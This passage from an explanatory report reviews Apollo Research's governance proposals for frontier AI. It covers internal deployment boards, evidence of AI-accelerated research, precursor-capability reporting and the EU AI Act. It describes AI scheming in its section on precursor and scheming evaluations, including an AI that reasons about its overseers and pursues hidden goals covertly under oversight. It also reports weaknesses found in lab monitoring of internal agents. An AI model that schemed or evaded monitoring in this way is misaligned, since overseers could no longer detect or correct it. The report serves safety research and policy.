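Stix and colleagues prefer a board of outside experts appointed by the company. They concede that such a board may fail if others can disband or overrule it, and they point to OpenAI, whose board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Within days he was back and most of the board had left.

Several of the plan's layers depend on the Board, which decides whether to use the system, writes the usage policy and passes information to the government. This weakens the possible defence that no single layer has to be perfect, because a company that replaced its Board would undermine all of these layers at once. The objection is especially serious if a small group tries to take power, because the executives who appoint the Board could be the people it has to stop.

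Stix and colleagues also suggest a board of government officials for systems that threaten national security. A company would find such a board much harder to overrule, but unless a law required one, the company would have to agree to it. A smaller change would be for the Internal Deployment Team to send its test results directly to a government agency, so that officials would still receive them if the company dismissed the Board.

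### What has happened since

By late 2026, AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests frontier models, spent eleven weeks there studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the benchmark analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

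This supports the expectation that companies would use AI to speed up their own research. The doubling happens to match the speed-up in Apollo's calculation, but METR measured performance on tasks, not algorithmic efficiency. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. Runaway progress therefore remains possible, though a single doubling doesn't show that more will follow.

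Stix and colleagues were also right to expect secrecy. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, but readers cannot check the reasoning.

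According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic told the public in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic added that the speed had plausibly more than doubled. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that, based on what it expected from future models, it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

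When Apollo published its recommendations, it could say that governance of internal deployment was absent. That is no longer true of Anthropic, which by October 2025 had written a risk report on both internal and public use of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined that report in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR (2026) also judged that Anthropic's next assessment of automated research, in February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion.

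In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic published figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. This was more than Apollo had asked companies to make public, which was only an outline of their safety arrangements.

Having controls does not guarantee that they work. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI said it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

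Anthropic has also restricted how it uses its own new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. This resembles the usage restrictions that Stix and colleagues proposed, except that their plan would make permission depend on test results, whereas Anthropic's wait ends after a fixed time. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer inadequate. On what he calls an optimistic assumption, six more generations of models would separate the start of full self-improvement from extremely capable AI, and the waits would total only 84 days. Two weeks could still be useful if evaluators spent them testing the model and had the power to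 extend the wait.

The prediction that companies would stop releasing their strongest systems has been less accurate. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, both before deployment. Anthropic held back its Mythos model after revealing it in April but released a version to the public in June, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users…*. Competition has so far given companies a reason to sell strong models as well as to withhold them.

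The models sold to the public may still differ from those staff use. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes how Anthropic had secretly limited the public version's usefulness for AI research, the use that Stix and colleagues expected companies to keep for themselves. The company reversed the policy after researchers and developers complained. In November, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. If Anthropic keeps using those models itself in the meantime, it will be doing what Stix and colleagues predicted, though out of concern about misuse rather than to gain an advantage over competitors.

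## What Apollo asked of governments, and what the law requires

One of Apollo's earliest requests to governments, in October 2023, was for a new regulator. Since then, Apollo has mostly asked officials to use powers, promises or laws that already exist.

### Britain: a regulator that could license companies

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a British government body that tested advanced models. In *Recommendations for the next stages of the Frontier AI Taskforce*, Apollo Research proposed turning it into a regulator in five steps. The Taskforce would coordinate testing at home and abroad, fund outside researchers, advise the government, inspect the riskiest AI systems, and issue licences to private companies if Britain came to require them. The government would be legally required to explain either how it would carry out the Taskforce's advice or why it rejected it. Apollo took this idea from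 the Climate Change Act 2008.

Apollo also wanted the Taskforce to concentrate on national security. The Taskforce would run a confidential process, together with AI companies, that could stop the publication of strategically sensitive information. It would also work with the intelligence agencies GCHQ and SIS to plan responses to emergencies such as the illegal spread of a model.

The following month, the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The new body took on testing and research but gained no power to license anyone.

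### The United States: from shared standards to military purchasing

In October 2023, President Biden ordered the standards agency NIST to write guidance on testing advanced AI. In its comment, Apollo Research asked NIST for official definitions, because people in the field used the same terms differently. Apollo used "red-teaming" for a search that shows an ability exists, and "benchmarking" for an estimate of how often a behaviour occurs. It wanted tests to cover an AI system with every affordance it might realistically get.

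As it had in 2023, Apollo argued for testers independent of the developer. It cited the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which investigators criticised regulators for leaving so much safety checking to the manufacturer.

The comment also asked for a government agency to collect reports of harm and near misses involving AI, much as the FDA monitors medicines after approving them. The agency would then examine which tests had failed to predict the problem and who had run them, so it would also scrutinize firms such as Apollo.

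President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Apollo's more recent American proposals concern the AI that defence and intelligence agencies buy. Apollo recommends that these agencies expand their existing testing to cover scheming and whether people can keep a system under control. The agencies could pay for this through "Other Transaction" authority, which allows contracts outside the usual purchasing rules. In an article for *Lawfare*, Apollo argued that a capable model may still be unreliable, and that agencies could test for this without extra bureaucracy.

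A large buyer can require such tests without waiting for Congress to pass a law. But its conditions apply only to what it buys, not to systems that a company keeps for its own staff.

### Five positions for any government

The five policy positions that Apollo Research published in 2024 are:

- Evaluations are not enough on their own, so governments need several layers of protection.
- Testing should continue throughout a system's life. Before staff start using a system, the company should have a safety case for it.
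- Governments should compare test results with later incidents and stop using tests, or testers, that do not work.
- Outside evaluators need professional standards and oversight.
- Countries should share information about AI capabilities so that they can respond together to serious threats.

The last position, which developed from a submission to the United Nations' advisory body on AI, mentions international treaties and cross-border licensing. The five positions are themes rather than draft rules, and Apollo did not specify the thresholds or penalties a law should contain.

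Apollo also gave input to the European Union's Code of Practice, according to Apollo's 2025 overview of its governance work. The overview does not include the text of that input or describe what Apollo asked for, so readers can't use it to compare Apollo's requests with the final Code.

### Reporting the early signs of a dangerous ability

Apollo's most detailed request is about what companies should tell governments before releasing a model. By late 2024, all the leading developers had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include a promise to share safety information with "trusted actors" such as their home governments. The commitments did not specify what to share or when. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) found that companies usually disclosed a model's abilities at release or later. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4o in May 2024 and published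 its safety report in August.

Pistillo and Stix proposed that companies report "precursory capabilities", the simpler skills that a dangerous ability requires. They borrowed the idea from nuclear safety, where engineers map the chain of events that could lead to an accident. In their example, a thief breaking into a vault has to be able to pick locks, which takes skill with tools, which in turn takes good hand-eye coordination.

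For scheming, the chain starts with a system that can reason about itself. Further along, the system can work out that people have power over it and might stop it if they discovered its goals. Later, it can pursue those goals covertly, eventually even under strong oversight. Pistillo and Stix sort these skills into zones by how close they are to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards.

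A developer would tell its national AI safety institute as soon as its own tests found a precursor. The institute would guard the information more strictly as the model approached a red line, if necessary by classifying it. The institute would also share it with institutes in other countries that could keep it secure. Pistillo and Stix thought companies would be more willing to confide in these institutes because the institutes do not compete with them.

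A precursor is necessary for the dangerous ability but does not guarantee it. Many people with good hand-eye coordination, for example, never learn to pick a lock. A government should therefore expect false alarms, but the system should almost never miss a real danger, because a model that can scheme must already have the precursors.

### How well the precursor tests worked

Apollo could check this with its own data because it had built tests for two supposed precursors of scheming in May 2024 and direct tests of scheming by that December. It published the comparison in July 2025 in *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power*.

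One precursor was a model's ability to reason about itself. In one test, the model had to write an email containing a particular word, but a filter garbled the word, so the model had to notice this and change the filter. The other precursor was the ability to keep track of what someone else knows. For example, the model might have to order supplies for a gender-reveal party without letting the parent find out the baby's sex early. The scheming tests gave a model a goal and let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else.

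Apollo ran 22 models 100 times on each test. Each test had easy, medium and hard versions, with fewer hints as the difficulty rose.

Scores on the precursor tests correlated strongly with a model's general ability (0.816). For the scheming tests, the correlation was 0.412, which was not statistically significant. Apollo then looked for a precursor score that could serve as an alarm, meaning that no model scoring below it did well on the scheming tests. It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because their scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Many of the more useful pairs missed models that could scheme.

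The easy precursor tests had some predictive value, but Apollo called the hard ones "neutral or actively misleading" and judged the whole set clearly too unreliable for high-stakes decisions.

The hard precursor tests often depended on one odd insight, such as recognising that something was altering the model's own output. Even very capable models rarely checked for this. The scheming tests were also flawed, because they measured a model's inclination to scheme as well as its ability to do so.

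These results show that a model can fail a test of self-reasoning and still scheme. They do not refute the idea that scheming requires self-reasoning, but they are a serious problem for the reporting plan because governments would receive test results. The evidence comes from one small set of tests, and Apollo described the analysis as less rigorous than a full paper. Apollo now advises evaluators to test for the dangerous ability directly where they can, though this loses some of the early warning that made precursors attractive. Its later overview of its governance work still presents precursors as a basis for reports to governments and as tripwires for companies, without mentioning this result.

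### Does the EU AI Act cover internal deployment?

The AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. In its 2025 report on the subject, Apollo cited 18 laws and bills whose wording might already cover it, though legislatures had enacted only three of them at the time. Many define "deploy" as "use", and some American bills explicitly include internal use. Apollo said it was not recommending a creative reading of any of them.

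For the AI Act, the report relied on the phrase "putting into service". Article 3(11), reproduced in Springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024), defines this to include supplying an AI system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its European staff a new system seems to meet this definition.

However, the report applied the phrase to both AI models and AI systems, while the Act applies it only to systems. The current text of Article 2(1) (*Article 2 Scope*) covers providers that put AI systems into service, but it covers providers of general-purpose models only when they place those models on the market. Article 3(11) mentions only systems. This matters because the duty to assess and reduce "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models, falls on the providers of those models.

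*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) set out four ways the Act might cover an internally deployed AI system.

| Wording in Article 2(1) | Internal use it might cover | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| "Putting into service" | A developer supplies a system to its own staff in the EU | Applies to systems, not directly to models |
| "Placing on the market" | A developer makes a system available in the EU for use in its own business | Stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase |
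| Deployers in the EU | A European developer, or a foreign developer's European staff, use a system | Does not reach use by staff elsewhere |
| Output used in the EU | A system runs abroad and European staff use its results | Does not apply if the results stay abroad |

All four require some connection with Europe. An American developer that kept both the system and its results away from European staff could argue that none applies. Pistillo acknowledges that it is unclear how authorities will interpret "in the Union".

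Pistillo bases the case for covering models on Recital 97, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act. Under the recital, a company's own model counts as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Developers normally do this before staff use a model for serious work, because the model needs tools and access to data.

The next sentence of the recital, in the copy published by Mishcon de Reya, is a problem for this argument. It exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and people's rights are not affected. Pistillo quotes the exemption in a footnote but does not discuss it. He also cites European Commission guidelines that list use for "internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. But the Commission's *General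 FAQ* counts such use as placing on the market only if the processes are essential to a product or service for others, or affect people's rights.

For the most capable models, there is a better, more direct argument for Apollo's conclusion than any in Pistillo's memorandum. The recital also says that models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant duties, and the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly excludes them from the exemption for internal use.

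The question remains open, because a recital can help explain a law but cannot override its articles. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A developer could argue that its internal model is still at that stage. Pistillo would reply that the stage ends once the model is part of a working system.

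### Is AI research "scientific research"?

Article 2(6) exempts AI that a company has built and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption could matter a great deal, because Apollo's main worry about internal use is AI that does AI research.

Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, as covering only systems that a company both builds and uses solely for science, so a general model that also helps the legal department would not qualify. Another recital contrasts scientific research with "product-oriented" research, which the Act does cover once a system is in service. The Act defines neither term.

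Pistillo looks for definitions in REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product research includes work such as scaling up a factory process. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study that flaw would be scientific research, while finding ways to use computer chips more efficiently would be product research.

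He also points out where the analogy fails. Size is a poor guide, because the Large Hadron Collider is an enormous scientific project. Purpose can be unclear too, since a new learning method may start as general science and end up in the company's next product.

A developer could also cite a more favourable comparison, the EU's data protection law (GDPR). As Pistillo mentions in a footnote, the GDPR takes a broad view of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. If the Commission or a court adopted that view, a company might put a general-purpose model inside a system built only for AI research and claim the exemption for that system. Pistillo recognises that the wording of Article 2(6) could allow this.

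Article 2(8) is less of an obstacle. It excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, which Pistillo takes to mean before any use, including internal use. That reading is sensible, but it leaves unclear when staff have stopped testing a system and started relying on it.

Pistillo calls the Act's application to internal deployment an "open question", but his conclusion also says Article 2(1) sets a "clear-cut rule". The first description fits his evidence better. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left the disputed wording of Article 2 unchanged. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, including with fines, so a dispute over an internal model could force an answer.

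### What California, New York and the Code require

American states have dealt with internal use more directly. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted the RAISE Act in December. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares both laws, as they stood in January 2026, with the European rules and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), a federal bill from September 2025.

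| Rules | Treatment of internal use | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks from it | Confidential summaries every quarter; incident reports within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Nearly the same duties, for models with a link to New York | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; registration of developers |
| EU Code of Practice | Covered if the AI Act covers the model | A general description of safety procedures; a detailed report only when the model goes on the market; reports of serious incidents |
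| AIREA (bill) | Developers must cooperate, but the ban on non-compliant deployment applies only to outside release | Code, training data and model weights on request |

The state laws come close to what Apollo called targeted transparency, since officials learn about internal risks that the public does not. But they receive summaries rather than test results, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way for officials to check what a company tells them.

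Both state laws also require a developer to review its risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, and neither defines the word. A company might argue that use by one research team is not extensive, even if that team is building the next model.

Internal systems can also change constantly, since no customers depend on a stable version. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and adds tools throughout February. By March the system may be far more capable, yet the company may have judged each change too small to report. The European Code has a similar weakness because the developer decides whether a change matters. Internal deployment may also have no clear start date, which complicates Apollo's proposal that a board approve each system beforehand.

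Regulators also have trouble finding systems that nobody has released. Under AIREA, officials could demand a model's weights, but they would first have to know the model existed. New York's register shows which companies to ask, but not which systems those companies are running. California's whistleblower protections may help if an employee recognises a problem and is willing to report it.

Kwon and Casper agree with Pistillo that the AI Act probably covers most internal systems. They follow his reasoning closely and use his two main examples of exempt research, so their agreement adds little independent support.

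### Evidence of influence

Apollo Research has come to claim more influence on legislation. In its 2025 overview, it wrote that its work on evaluations had informed its input to the Code and to several American bills. In the later version, it wrote that the work "has informed and continues to inform legislative frameworks" in Europe and America. Neither version identifies a clause that Apollo helped to shape.

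Both list the officials Apollo has met, including staff of the EU AI Office, American intelligence officers, Senate staff and members of the House of Lords. It clearly has access to people who write and apply the rules, but the lists don't show whether anyone took Apollo's advice.

Apollo's report on internal deployment may have influenced SB 53, which California enacted five months later, but others had also raised the issue. In October 2024, President Biden told the Commerce Department to test whether AI could automate the development of other models, and several other researchers wrote about internal deployment in 2025. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) attributes the Californian rule to growing interest in the subject and does not credit Apollo.

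The Code resembles Apollo's work more closely. According to Kwon and Casper, it calls for new evaluations when a model's computing power or affordances change. Sharkey and colleagues had argued in 2023 that changes in affordances should trigger audits, using the same unusual word. Apollo may have influenced this rule, but the drafters could also have reached it some other way. A statement from one of them, or a dated submission containing the proposal, would be much stronger evidence of influence, but Apollo's overviews provide neither.
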